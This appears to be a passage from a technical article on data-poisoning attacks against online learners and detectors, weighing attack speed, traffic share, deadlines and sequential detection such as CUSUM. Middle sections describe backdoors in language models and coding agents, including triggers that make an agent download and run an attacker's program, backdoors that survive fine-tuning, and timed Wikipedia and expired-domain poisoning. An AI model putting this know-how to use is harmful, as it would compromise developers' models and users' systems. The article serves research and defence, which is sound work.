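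A more promising rule discards the stored point nearest to the new one. Similar poisoned points would then mostly replace one another, and the detector would keep its more varied clean data. Kloft and Laskov tested this rule on artificial data with 2 to 100 dimensions, using a window of 100 points and 500 poisoned samples per run. The attacker placed each sample as far as possible, in the direction of A, from the point it would replace.

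The displacement still grew in proportion to the number of samples. With few dimensions, the attack was about as slow as against a learner with unlimited memory, at least over the range tested. With many dimensions, it was slightly faster than against average-out, because a new point could lie far from its nearest neighbour and still replace it. A rule that looks safe in two dimensions may therefore give no protection to a detector that monitors hundreds of features.

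### When most of the data is clean

An attacker rarely supplies every sample. Suppose that each new sample comes from the attacker with probability ν, and that the clean samples average out at the original centre. Under average-out, a poisoned sample pushes the mean forward by 1/n radii, while a clean one pulls it back by D/n on average. The expected change per sample is therefore

[ν − (1 − ν)·D] / n.

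The pull from clean samples grows with the displacement D, but the push from poisoned samples does not. They balance at D = ν/(1−ν), which is the ratio of poisoned to clean samples. The expected displacement never exceeds this value, however long the attack lasts. An attacker with 5% of the traffic sends one sample for every 19 clean ones, so the limit is 1/19, or about 0.053 radii.

After i samples, clean and poisoned together, the expected displacement is

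[1 − (1 − (1−ν)/n)^i] · ν/(1−ν).

With n = 1,000 and ν = 5%, the mean covers half the distance to the cap in about 730 samples and 90% in about 2,420, of which about 121 are poisoned. After that, the attacker's samples do little more than hold the mean in place. In Kloft and Laskov's simulations, which used a window of 100,000 and runs of 500,000 samples, the average of ten runs followed the formula closely.

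The next table applies the formula to a target 0.18 radii beyond the edge of the ball, again with n = 1,000.

| Attacker's share | Cap, in radii | Samples until success | Of which poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | never | – |
| 15% | 0.176 | never | – |
| 16% | 0.19 | 3,450 | 552 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 1,590 | 318 |
| 50% | 1 | 397 | 198 |
| 100% | none | 180 | 180 |

These are expected values, and near the threshold a lucky run of poisoned samples could change the outcome. Spreading an attack thinly can work just above the threshold, but it takes three times as many poisoned samples as an attack with full control, because clean data undoes much of each poisoned sample's effect.

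For an attacker with a small share of the traffic, the cap does not depend on n, and the detector's memory affects only how soon the displacement approaches it. A window of 10,000 would raise the number of samples needed to reach 90% of the cap from 2,420 to about 24,200. With unlimited memory the mean approaches the same cap, and a detector that started with 1,000 clean points would take about 10,300 samples to reach 90% of it.

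The formula assumes that the detector learns from every clean sample, but this assumption becomes less safe as the attack progresses. Once the ball has moved, some clean samples fall outside it. The detector rejects them, so they no longer pull the mean back, and the attacker's share of the accepted data rises.

To prevent this, Kloft and Laskov added a limit on false alarms. If the detector starts to reject more than a fraction α of clean samples, the operators restore an earlier safe state and the attacker has to begin again. If the clean data is symmetric along the direction of attack, the expected displacement then never exceeds

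[ν + α(1−ν)] / [(1−ν)(1−α)].

For an attacker with 5% of the traffic, the cap is 0.058 when α is 0.5% and 0.063 when α is 1%, compared with 0.053 in the simpler calculation. To apply the limit, operators need to estimate how often the detector rejects clean data. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing new data for a period such as 24 hours and letting the detector learn from it only once there is enough for a reliable estimate.

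### The test on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested these predictions on ten days of web traffic from a Fraunhofer research institute. They drew 2,950 of the 145,069 requests as normal data. They generated the malicious requests with a standard security-testing tool, producing 69 examples of 20 exploits. The detector described each request by the three-byte sequences it contained.

Kloft and Laskov first gave the attacker full control of a detector that stored 250 requests and discarded the nearest one. The detector accepted each of the 20 exploits after the attacker had replaced only 2% to 35% of the stored requests, or roughly 5 to 88. The displacement grew in proportion to the number of samples, as predicted, but at about half the rate for average-out. They attributed the difference to the approximations made in turning an ideal point into a real request.

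They then calculated the share of traffic an attacker would need if the rest were clean. The exploits lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii beyond the edge of the ball, which corresponds to shares of 5.5% to 15.2%. Fifteen of the 20 exploits required at least 13%, and the other five required less than 10%.

Simulated attacks on an average-out detector agreed well with these thresholds. The predicted threshold for the most distant exploit was 15.2%, and the attack succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%. The predicted threshold for the nearest exploit was 5.5%, and the attack succeeded with 6% and failed with 4.5%. The failed attacks ran for about ten times the length of the window, and their displacement had levelled off long before they ended.

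All the exploits lay so close to the ball that unlimited memory would have given little protection from an attacker with full control. With 1,000 initial points, the most distant exploit would have taken about 196 poisoned samples instead of 179. The exponential growth in the number of samples needed matters only for targets much further away than any in this test.

Kloft and Laskov argue that generating 15% of the traffic could be prohibitively expensive on a highly visible site. It may be easy on a smaller one. The institute's server received about 14,500 requests a day, so an attacker would have needed to send about 2,600 a day, or fewer than two a minute, to reach 15%, the highest of the thresholds. The cap therefore protects a busy service much better than a quiet one.

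### Filters that stay still

The detector's ball moves with the data it filters, so each poisoned sample it accepts lets the attacker use a more extreme one next. If the ball had stayed centred on the original clean data, no number of samples could have moved the mean by more than one radius, because the average of points inside a ball is also inside it. Wang and colleagues studied fixed filters like this for classifiers that learn by online gradient descent.

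The semi-online attacker has a target model w* and succeeds if the final model is within a distance ε of w*. The learner uses logistic regression with labels of +1 and −1, so each sample (x, y) moves the model by a positive multiple of y·x. One can picture each sample as an arrow pointing in that direction. The filter determines which arrows the attacker may use.

In what Wang and colleagues call the easy regime, the filter permits short vectors that point from the current model towards the target. A simple attack sends these repeatedly, and each one reduces the remaining distance by at least a fixed fraction. The attack therefore needs at most about C·log(λ/ε) samples, where λ is the length of w* and C depends on the learning rate and the filter. Making the attack ten times more precise, by reducing ε tenfold, adds only a constant number of samples.

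For example, suppose that the current model and the target have length 1 and point in opposite directions, and that the learning rate is 0.01. If inputs can be up to length 1, the formula in the proof guarantees that about 1,590 samples will bring the model within 0.1 of the target, and about 1,220 more will bring it within 0.01. If a stricter filter limits inputs to length 0.1, the attack still works but is slower, and the formula guarantees that the model will be within 0.1 of the target after about 12,300 samples.

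In the hard regime, no number of poisoned samples is enough. This happens, for instance, when every permitted arrow points at least slightly away from the target, because such arrows can't add up to a move towards it, whatever their number or lengths. Clean samples that pass the filter don't help the attacker, because the same restriction applies to them.

Between these regimes, the filter permits inputs in the right direction but not small ones. Whether the attack can succeed, and how many samples it takes, depends on which inputs are permitted. Wang and colleagues give an example with a single parameter, which the attacker wants to raise from 0.5 to 1 at a learning rate of 1. An attacker who can choose any input up to 10 needs only one sample, an input of about 1.63. If the only permitted input is 10, the attacker needs at least 8 samples, and if it is 20, at least 551. Large inputs barely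 move the parameter because the model already classifies them with great confidence. If the only permitted input is 2.5, the first sample raises the parameter past the target to 1.058, and further samples can only raise it more.

### Which filters stop an attack?

Wang and colleagues analysed four filters. The norm filter limits only the length of an input. The labelling oracle lets the attacker submit inputs, but a person or program outside the attacker's control labels them. The centroid filter rejects an input that lies too far from the centre of its class. The slab filter also measures distance from the class centre, but only along the line that joins the two class centres. The defender calculates these centres from clean data that the attacker cannot alter.

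| Filter | When a fast attack is possible | When no attack can reach the target |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | always | never |
| Labelling oracle | correct labels permit short arrows towards the target | correct labels permit only arrows that point away from it |
| Centroid | the limit is loose enough to admit inputs near zero | the limit is tight and both class centres give arrows that point away from the target |
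| Slab | the limit is loose enough to admit inputs near zero | the limit is tight and the target lies in the opposite direction from the arrows of both classes |

Inputs near zero matter because they produce small updates to the model. In the experiments, zero was the average of all the data, so an input near it was not typical of either class. A filter that accepts such inputs with any label lets the attacker nudge the model in useful directions.

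Wang and colleagues tested all the filters except the labelling oracle, for which they had no suitable source of labels. They used images of the digits 1 and 7, images of bags and sandals, film reviews, and a small data set on breast cancer. The attacker tried to reverse the model that clean data would have produced by adding 80 to 200 poisoned samples at the end of the stream. For the images, the attacker added 100 poisoned samples after about 8,000 clean ones.

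The norm filter gave the least protection. The slab filter was potentially the strongest, because it could remain in the hard regime while accepting 70% to 80% of clean data. An attack designed for fixed data sets was ineffective against the online learner, even when the researchers tried its samples in 100 random orders and kept the best result.

Some attacks failed where the theory predicted they could succeed. Wang and colleagues suspected that the filter had made these attacks too slow for the number of samples available, so they repeated the tests with a learning rate of 1 instead of 0.01 or 0.05. The attacks then came close to their target in the easy regime but still failed in the hard one. A test with a fixed number of samples can therefore make a slow attack look impossible, and a defender who relies on it may still be vulnerable to attackers who continue past that number.

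Even in the hard regime, the proof covers only a particular target model. An attacker might still do damage by moving the learner to a different model. In these experiments, however, the model's error rate on clean test data stayed low in the hard regime, which suggests that the attacks did little damage of any kind.

### A race between poison and clean data

Filters also reject clean samples, which slows honest learning. To measure this effect together with the poison's, Wang and colleagues tested an attacker who supplies 10% of the samples, at random positions, and wants the model to make mistakes throughout the stream. The error rate was usually lowest when the filter accepted 70% or 90% of clean data. Stricter filters removed too much of the data the learner needed, and looser ones let the poison take effect too quickly. The slab filter again performed best, and it kept errors low even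 when the attacker supplied 20% of the stream.

The effect of poisoning depended heavily on the difficulty of the task. On the breast cancer data, which has only nine features, clean samples quickly repaired the damage. On the film reviews, which have 100 features, attacks on weakly defended learners caused more than one mistake per poisoned sample.

Two constructed examples help explain this. In both, the attacker adds one poisoned sample for every ten clean ones, and the learner uses a norm filter. In the first, the data has a single feature, so every clean sample contains all the information the learner needs, and the attacker can cause mistakes on at most 10% of the clean samples. In the second, the data has 10,000 features, and each clean sample contains information about only one of them, while a poisoned sample can damage 1,000 at once. The attacker then has a more than 99% chance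 of causing mistakes on at least half of the first million clean samples.

The averaging detector is closer to the example with one feature, because every clean sample pulls the whole mean back towards the centre. The cap of ν/(1−ν) depends on this, so it does not hold for learners in general. An attacker with a small share of the data may do far more harm to a classifier if each clean sample corrects only a small part of the model.

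### Speed and reach

A longer memory, a lower learning rate or a stricter norm filter slows an attack, but an attacker who controls enough of the data can still succeed by continuing for longer if nothing else intervenes. The traffic-share cap and the hard regime limit how far the attacker can move the model, however long the attack lasts, so the attacker has to obtain a larger share of the data, find a weakness in the filter or choose another target.

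A limit on reach can still change with time, because the displacement of an averaging detector depends mainly on the attacker's share of recent data, within about one memory length, rather than the average share over the whole attack. Suppose a server receives 600 clean requests an hour by day and 60 at night, while the attacker sends 40 an hour throughout. The cap is 40/600, or 0.067 radii, by day and 40/60, or 0.67 radii, at night. If the displacement is already at the daytime cap when night begins, and the detector has a window of 1,000 requests, the displacement would reach 0.179 radii in about three and a half hours unless a false-alarm limit intervened. That is enough for the most distant exploit in the web test.

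## What deadlines does an attacker face?

At the server in the last example, the attacker shifts the detector's mean at night, and clean requests pull it back in the morning. If the night lasts twelve hours, the displacement reaches about 0.37 radii. The detector keeps accepting the most distant exploit for roughly 100 minutes after daytime traffic returns, so an attacker who waited until noon to send it would be too late.

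Clean data sets the deadline in that case. An attacker may also have to act by the time the training data is collected or the model is used against its target, or before information arrives that exposes the attack. An attack can meet one of these deadlines and still miss another.

### Being in place on the day

A spammer who plans to send a campaign on 1 July needs the filter to make mistakes that day, and poisoning that takes effect on 2 July is too late. Real cases with such a deadline are hard to find because outsiders seldom learn an attacker's plans, and the closest evidence is experimental.

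Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied backdoors in language models, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. In one experiment they fine-tuned a model, meaning they trained an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Most of the examples were harmless, some taught the model to refuse harmful requests, and the poisoned ones taught it to comply if the trigger followed the request. They placed the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, at the end or evenly throughout, and then tested the finished model, so the end of fine-tuning served as the date of use.

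Spreading the poison evenly worked best. Poison at the end worked about as well if there were at least 100 poisoned examples, while poison at the start mostly failed because the clean examples that followed weakened it. This resembles the averaging learner with a constant learning rate, except that twenty poisoned examples could implant a backdoor at the start but not at the end, as if the clean training had made the model harder to poison. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this. Poison at the end also works only if the learning rate is still high enough. When the rate fell steadily during fine-tuning, late poison failed because each example by then hardly moved the model.

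An attacker who plants a backdoor may also not need to know in advance when it will be used. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted backdoors in models that carry out tasks by issuing commands on a user's computer. The trigger makes the model download and run a program from an address that the attacker controls. The attacker can rewrite that program at any time, so they can decide what it should do long after the poisoning. One trigger was a file path containing a company's name, which would turn up in ordinary work at that company without the attacker doing anything further. Such an attacker only has to get the poison into the training data and hope that the backdoor lasts until the trigger appears.

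### Getting into the snapshot

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how a short-lived edit to Wikipedia can end up in training data. Wikipedia forbids programs from crawling its live site, so developers who want its text for training use periodic snapshots of the whole encyclopedia. In 2022, snapshots of the English edition began on the 1st and the 20th of each month. If a malicious edit is in place when the snapshot process copies that article, it stays in the snapshot even if an editor removes it from the site a minute later.

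An attacker must edit a Wikipedia article before the snapshot copies it, but editors may undo the change if it is made too early. Copying the English edition took nearly a day, but it followed a regular order, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach most articles to within about 30 minutes. In the 18 months of edits they examined, editors reversed about half of the bad edits within five minutes, but 32% of reversals took more than an hour and about 10% took more than a day.

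From these figures, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker with the best timing could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles. The estimate is cautious about timing because it counts an edit only if it was made before the earliest moment the article could have been copied and was still there at the latest such moment. Repeated attempts on the same article would raise the figure, while bans and limits on editing would lower it. Of the 35 other languages they analysed, 22 were easier to poison than English, partly because smaller editions take less time to copy and their timing is more regular. The median was 8.2% and the highest 25.3%. They worked entirely from past records and made no edits.

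An attack of this kind may last only minutes. It also has a very short earliness, in Wang and Feizi's terms. Certified defences that use timestamps work best when earliness is this short.

The schedule has changed since then. In January, Wikimedia (2026), the foundation that runs Wikipedia, decided to stop publishing mid-month snapshots and to offer files from a new export system alongside the old ones. It did not present either change as a defence against poisoning. An attacker now has one chance a month instead of two, but the monthly schedule doesn't narrow the window around each snapshot. The 6.5% figure describes the old system in 2022, so it may be too high or too low today.

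Instead of using the monthly snapshot, developers can get the text from Wikimedia Enterprise, a service for heavy users that offers bulk copies on a schedule the customer chooses and a live stream of every change. The customer's schedule is private, so an attacker can't look it up in advance. A developer who uses the live stream will receive both the malicious edit and its correction, so the result depends on whether training begins between the two.

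### A few hundred documents

How long an attacker needs before a collection date depends partly on how much poison the attack requires. Earlier research on language models assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model is a huge amount of text. Souly and colleagues tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters and were trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data, each containing ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish.

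The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough to teach models of every size to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data.

This is very different from the averaging detector, where the attacker's share of the traffic limits how far the attacker can move the mean. A likely reason is that every clean request pulls the detector's mean back, whereas clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change what the model outputs after it.

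If the number of documents an attack needs stays the same as models grow, a bigger training set doesn't call for a longer attack. One person with a website could publish 250 documents in a day. Interruption may be worse for this attacker, however, because placing only 100 of the documents may achieve nothing, whereas an attacker who stops halfway against an averaging learner still gets part of the displacement.

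Getting documents into the training data may also take longer than writing them. At the rate Carlini and colleagues estimated for English Wikipedia, an attacker would need about 3,800 well-timed edits for 250 to survive, and more if a surviving edit worked less well than a whole poisoned document. Making that many edits at once would probably exceed Wikipedia's editing limits. The attacker could avoid those limits by spreading the edits over several snapshots, but this would work only if developers combined the snapshots or the edits survived from one to the next.

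An attacker can also publish poison in less time than a model spends learning from it. Developers usually shuffle their training text, so 250 documents published in one afternoon end up spread throughout training, about one per billion tokens for a model with 13 billion parameters. This spread may help the attacker. When Souly and colleagues put more poisoned samples in each training batch, the attack needed more of them in total. They suspect that a model has to make a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data for the attack to work. If so, an attacker who concentrates poison in a single update of an online learner, which doesn't shuffle its data, would waste much of it. However, Souly and colleagues saw this effect when poison made up 10% to 50% of a batch, far more than a realistic attacker could expect.

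Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 poisoned documents applies to a simple behaviour. Hu and colleagues taught models a more complicated one and measured their poison as a share of 100 billion tokens. At the lowest share they tried, 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, the backdoor still worked some of the time in their largest model. That is close to the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. But all of Hu and colleagues' models learned from the same amount of text, so their results can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share matters.

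### Finishing too early

Poison that reaches the model in time can still fade before anyone uses the model. At η = 0.01, an exponential average loses half of any displacement D₀ every 69 clean samples. If the attack works only while the displacement is at least D*, the attacker can afford to finish at most

k = H · log₂(D₀/D*)

clean samples before the model is needed, where H is the half-life.

An attacker who has moved the learner four times as far as necessary can finish 138 samples early, which is about 17 hours at 200 messages a day. Doubling the displacement again would add only 69 samples, or about eight hours. To finish a week early, the attacker would have to move the learner about 1.3 million times as far as necessary.

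Finishing early can therefore be as useless as finishing late. Suppose a spammer plans to send 100 poisoned samples in a row, each pulling the average towards the same point. If only ten arrive before the campaign begins, the average has moved 9.6% of the way there. If all 100 arrive, it has moved 63% of the way, but the next 188 clean messages bring it back to 9.6%.

Other learners forget more slowly. If a learner gives all samples equal weight and has seen n of them when the attack stops, a fraction n/(n+k) of the displacement remains after k clean samples. The displacement halves after n clean samples and halves again after another 2n. A model that has stopped learning keeps the whole displacement.

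### Few poisoned tasks or many

An attacker can keep the poison's effect from fading by continuing to poison, but this works better for some kinds of poison than for others. Hu and Duan distinguish poison that shifts the average of the data from poison that only adds random scatter around it. For example, if all T samples in an ordinary mean contain the same error μ, the mean is wrong by μ however large T becomes. If the errors are instead independent, with mean zero and variance s², the expected squared error of the mean is s²/T, which shrinks towards zero as T grows.

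The table gives Hu and Duan's results for learners that limit how far each new task can move the model. "Recovery" means the model converges to a good solution as tasks accumulate.

| Tasks poisoned | Kind of poison | Can a defender guarantee recovery? |
|---|---|---|
| A constant fraction | Shifted mean, even if each shift is limited | No |
| A constant fraction | Added variance that grows at least as fast as the number of tasks | No |
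| A constant fraction | Added variance that grows more slowly than that | Yes |
| A fixed number | Either kind, of any size | Yes |

The guarantees hold for linear regression under further assumptions. In those cases the attacker has a soft deadline, because the damage fades but does not halve at regular intervals. Each task makes the learner's parameters harder to change, so the learner behaves more like an equal-weight average than an exponential one. An exponential average would always keep some of the scatter, and its variance would settle at ηs²/(2−η), or about 0.5% of s² when η is 0.01.

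Hu and Duan also ran tests on two sets of images, each divided into 100 tasks, and poisoned ten randomly chosen tasks with a shifted mean. Learners without a special defence improved more slowly than on clean data. One that stored examples from earlier tasks and kept training on them suffered less than one that didn't, because the stored examples were clean and counteracted the poisoning.

### Backdoors that survive further training

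In the averaging learner, every clean sample undoes some of the damage. In a large model, a clean sample may leave a backdoor untouched. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, analysed what one step of clean training does to a backdoor. Let the backdoor loss measure how far the model is from giving the attacker's response to the trigger. To a first approximation, a clean step changes this loss by

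−η · (g_clean · g_backdoor),

where the two g's are the gradients of the clean loss and the backdoor loss. If the gradients point in opposing directions, the backdoor loss rises and the backdoor weakens. If they are at right angles, clean training has no effect on the backdoor, and if they point the same way, clean training strengthens it.

Zhan and colleagues inserted backdoors into three models that fix software, then fine-tuned the models on clean examples, as a developer would. After 3,000 updates, the backdoor's success rate had fallen from 100% to between 7% and 20%. Further training with reinforcement learning barely changed that rate. In this scenario the attacker supplies the whole model and doesn't poison anyone's data, so the results apply only to how long a backdoor lasts.

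Before handing over the model, they then trained the backdoor to be stronger and more compatible with clean training. In the medium-sized model, this backdoor's success rate was 74% after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning, compared with 20% at both stages for the ordinary backdoor. The P-Trojan attack, from *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), uses a similar idea and chooses the trigger so that the gradients from backdoor training and clean training align.

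Hu and colleagues planted backdoors in models of three sizes by training them from scratch on text that was 0.1% poisoned, then put the models through three stages of clean training. The attack succeeded on a test request if the model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts. When the trigger was a file path, the attack on the largest model succeeded on 92.0% of requests after the first clean stage and 92.7% after the last. For the smallest model, the rate after the last stage was 13.1%. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the rate reached only 10.5% even for the largest model.

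The first clean stage did not weaken these backdoors. Attack success was low before that stage because the models had not yet learned the format in which users give them tasks. Once they had learned it, the backdoors became active. An attacker can therefore poison a model at a stage when the attack appears to have no effect.

Souly and colleagues saw much more fading. When they poisoned the start of fine-tuning and followed it with 100,000 clean examples, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. In another test, the backdoor made a model answer English questions in German, and as few as 50 to 100 examples of German questions with English answers weakened it considerably. The two tests used different models and backdoors, but they suggest that a small amount of clean data that contradicts the backdoor can weaken it more than a large amount of unrelated data. Backdoors can also fade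 at a different pace from the exponential average. During continued pretraining on general text, a backdoor's success fell roughly with the logarithm of the training time, so it dropped quickly at first and then more slowly.

The amount of poison may explain part of the disagreement. Hu and colleagues' main experiments used about 100 million poisoned tokens, over 200 times as many as 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents contain. Even together, the two headline results therefore don't show that 250 documents will produce a backdoor that survives a developer's later training 92% of the time.

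### Until the true labels arrive

An attack may also have to succeed before anyone discovers it, and in some systems discovery takes a long time. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) uses the term "blind period" for the time between a model's decision and the arrival of the correct answer. A bank often learns that a card payment was fraudulent only days or weeks later, when the customer complains. In medicine the delay can be months or years. Financial firms also check new models at length before using them, so six months or more can pass between the first sign of a problem and its confirmation.

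This delay can help an attacker if the bank trains its model on payments before their outcomes are confirmed. If it trains only on confirmed outcomes, poisoned data is delayed as long as all other data. But if the bank treats every payment as honest until someone disputes it, retrains its model each night and usually hears of disputes after 30 days, a fraudulent payment could influence about 30 successive models as an example of honest behaviour before the bank could correct its label.

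Solozobov simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days with a data set of about 590,000 transactions. Monitoring that didn't use the true labels detected every artificial change in the mix of inputs, but missed changes that affected only the relationship between the inputs and fraud. These tests involved drift and not poisoning, but a monitor of inputs would also miss an attacker who falsifies labels and leaves the inputs alone. Sequential detectors that rely on the model's errors can't help during a blind period either, because they can't count an error until the true label arrives.

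Once a defender has confirmed a few poisoned samples, the rest may be easy to find. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) compares the other training images with a small set that experts have verified as clean or poisoned. Against attacks that used no trigger on a standard image collection, the method found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images and discarded less than 2% of the data. Finding the first few is harder. Han and colleagues cite an earlier study in which professional inspectors missed over 86% of poisoned images that had correct labels and subtly altered content.

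An attack that uses more samples is more likely to be detected. If an inspector has a 1% chance of recognising each poisoned sample, an attack with 20 samples has an 82% chance of going undetected, while one with 250 has an 8% chance. But detection stops an attack only if the defender still has time to act. If a Wikipedia editor spots a malicious edit an hour after a snapshot is taken, the editor can correct the article, but the snapshot will still contain the edit.

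### Attacks without a deadline

Once poison is in an archive that nobody reviews, the attacker can wait. Wikimedia has deleted old snapshots after about six months, according to the description of *Wikipedia XML revision history data dumps* from 20 April 2017, but researchers uploaded those files elsewhere so that others could repeat their work. The files contain records of edits, not article text, but an archived copy of article text would preserve any malicious edit it contained. Every model later trained on that copy would learn from the edit, no matter how quickly earlier models forgot it.

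Carlini and colleagues found another case in large image collections, many of which are only lists of web addresses with captions. Each developer downloads the pictures separately. When a website's name registration lapses, anyone can buy the name and serve different pictures from the old addresses. The buyer doesn't need to know when developers will download the collection, because every later download will include the replacements. In 2023, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two collections with at least 400 million images each. In a simulated attack on one of them, replacing 1,000 images made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

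Waiting helps the attacker in this case, because more domain names lapse as a collection ages. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs of such an attack and found none. The maintainers of six of the ten collections they studied now publish a digital fingerprint of each original image, which developers can check against the image they download. To pass this check, an attacker now has to replace the image before the maintainer records its fingerprint. The check also rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing. In one collection of 3.3 million images from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of them matched the originals exactly. If a developer skips the check to keep the other 1.8 million, the attacker no longer faces this deadline.

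## Is a slow attack easier or harder to detect than a fast one?

An attacker without a deadline can spread the poison over more samples, so that each one looks more ordinary. However, *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026), which studies models that predict numbers, reports that poisoned points that are harder to detect also do less damage, so the attacker needs more of them. The extra points give the defender more to examine.

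This example uses the learner that tracks an average with η = 0.01, and assumes that clean samples follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ. The attacker wants to move the average by 0.5σ and shifts every sample by the same amount until the attack ends. An attack of 10 samples has to shift each one by 5.2σ, while an attack of 1,000 samples needs shifts of only 0.5σ. A defender who flags any sample more than 3σ above the clean mean would flag about 0.1% of clean samples, 99% of the samples in the short attack and 0.6% of those in the long one.

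A check on single samples exposes the fast attack immediately but seems to miss the slow one. A defender who counts the flags might still notice the slow attack, because the rule flags about six of 1,000 samples, compared with the one or two it would flag in clean data.

### Adding up the evidence

A sequential detector does this kind of counting more efficiently. It adds up evidence over many samples and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) dates efficient detectors of this type to the 1950s and 1960s, after the statistician Abraham Wald founded sequential analysis.

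The detector needs a measure of how strongly one sample points to an attack. Let f₀(x) be the probability density of a sample x in clean data and f₁(x) its density during the attack. The log-likelihood ratio is

ℓ(x) = log [f₁(x) / f₀(x)].

The log-likelihood ratio is positive if the sample is more likely under attack than in clean data, and negative if it is less likely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A ratio of one nat means the sample is about 2.7 times as likely under attack as in clean data.

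For Gaussian data whose mean rises by δ standard deviations, the formula becomes ℓ(x) = δx − δ²/2, where x is also measured in standard deviations from the clean mean. In clean data, ℓ averages −δ²/2. During the attack it averages +δ²/2. This second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions:

D(f₁‖f₀) = ∫ f₁(x) log [f₁(x) / f₀(x)] dx.

The average evidence per poisoned sample depends on the square of the shift, so halving the shift cuts it to a quarter. If the attacker then needs twice as many samples, the total evidence falls by half. Going slower therefore helps the attacker as long as doubling the duration lets them halve the shift.

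The best-known sequential detector is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. It keeps a running total W, which starts at zero and changes with each sample:

W(n) = max(0, W(n−1) + ℓ(x(n))).

The alarm sounds when W reaches a threshold b. Suppose the imaginary spam filter tracks the length of emails, and the defender is looking for a rise of one standard deviation. Five emails arrive with lengths of 0.2, 1.4, 0.9, −0.3 and 2.0 standard deviations from the mean. Their log-likelihood ratios are −0.3, 0.9, 0.4, −0.8 and 1.5, so W is 0, 0.9, 1.3, 0.5 and 2.0 after each email in turn. W resets to zero whenever it would become negative, because a long run of clean data would otherwise build up a large negative total that an attack would have to cancel before it could set off the alarm.

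### How long detection takes

During an attack, W rises by about D(f₁‖f₀) per sample, so the average detection delay is roughly

delay ≈ b / D(f₁‖f₀).

At a threshold of 5, a shift of 0.79σ provides 0.31 nats per sample and takes about 16 samples to detect. A shift of 0.05σ provides 0.00125 nats per sample and takes about 4,000 samples. If the filter receives 200 messages a day, the larger shift takes about two hours to detect and the smaller one about 20 days.

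The rule gives only a rough average, especially for small shifts and low thresholds. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give an example in which the mean rises by 0.1σ after 500 samples, too little to see on a graph of the data. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detected the change after 60 samples, although the formula gives 400. Lowering the threshold to 1 would have detected the change sooner but also caused a false alarm at sample 112.

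A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) shows that with a threshold of b, the average time to a false alarm on clean data is at least e^b samples. For a threshold of 5, that is 148 samples, or less than a day of mail. Guaranteeing an average of 100,000 samples, or 500 days, requires a threshold of about 11.5, which raises the two detection delays from 16 and 4,000 samples to about 37 and 9,200.

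The added delay is small compared with the reduction in false alarms. The same survey simulated a related detector, which calculates the probability that a change has already happened. When the mean of the data rose by one standard deviation, making false alarms a thousand times less likely only about doubled the average delay, from 13.9 to 27.6 samples.

When false alarms must be very rare, no detector can have a worst-case average delay much below log(1/α) / D(f₁‖f₀), where α is the permitted rate of false alarms per sample. CUSUM comes close to this limit. An attacker who halves the shift therefore makes detection take about four times as long, whichever detector the defender chooses.

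Ordinary statistical tests are poorly suited to continuous monitoring because repeated use produces too many false alarms. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, run once a day on clean mail, raises one about every 20 days. In the experiments in *Detection of data drift and outliers affecting machine learning model performance* (2020), tests that did not account for repeated use missed few changes but raised far too many false alarms.

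A defender can sometimes increase the evidence in each sample. In *Quickest Detection of Deception Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, Naha, Teixeira and colleagues (2022) studied attackers who replace a machine's sensor readings with fakes. The defender adds small random movements to the machine's controls. Only real readings respond to these movements, so the KL divergence rises and the detection delay falls. The movements make the machine run less well, so the defender adds them only once it starts to suspect an attack.

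### A window of about 125 samples

The averaging learner shows how the number of samples and the evidence in each one combine. After T samples with a constant shift of s, the average has moved by s(1 − 0.99^T). To reach 0.5σ, the attacker needs

s = 0.5σ / (1 − 0.99^T),

and the total evidence is T·s²/(2σ²). The next table is an illustration calculated from these formulas, with a CUSUM threshold of 5 and a detector that uses exactly the right value of s.

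| Planned duration | Shift of each sample | Total evidence, in nats | Average samples until the alarm | Displacement at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2σ | 137 | 1 | 0.05σ |
| 100 | 0.79σ | 31.1 | 16 | 0.12σ |
| 125 | 0.70σ | 30.5 | 20 | 0.13σ |
| 1,000 | 0.50σ | 125 | 40 | 0.17σ |

The total is lowest at about 125 samples, slightly more than the learner's memory length of 100. In a much shorter attack, doubling the duration almost halves the shift, so the total falls. In a much longer attack, the average has already settled, so each further sample adds 0.125 nats to the total and only keeps the average where it is.

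All four attacks contain far more evidence than the threshold of 5, so on average the alarm sounds well before they finish. The longer attacks get further before that, but none covers half the distance.

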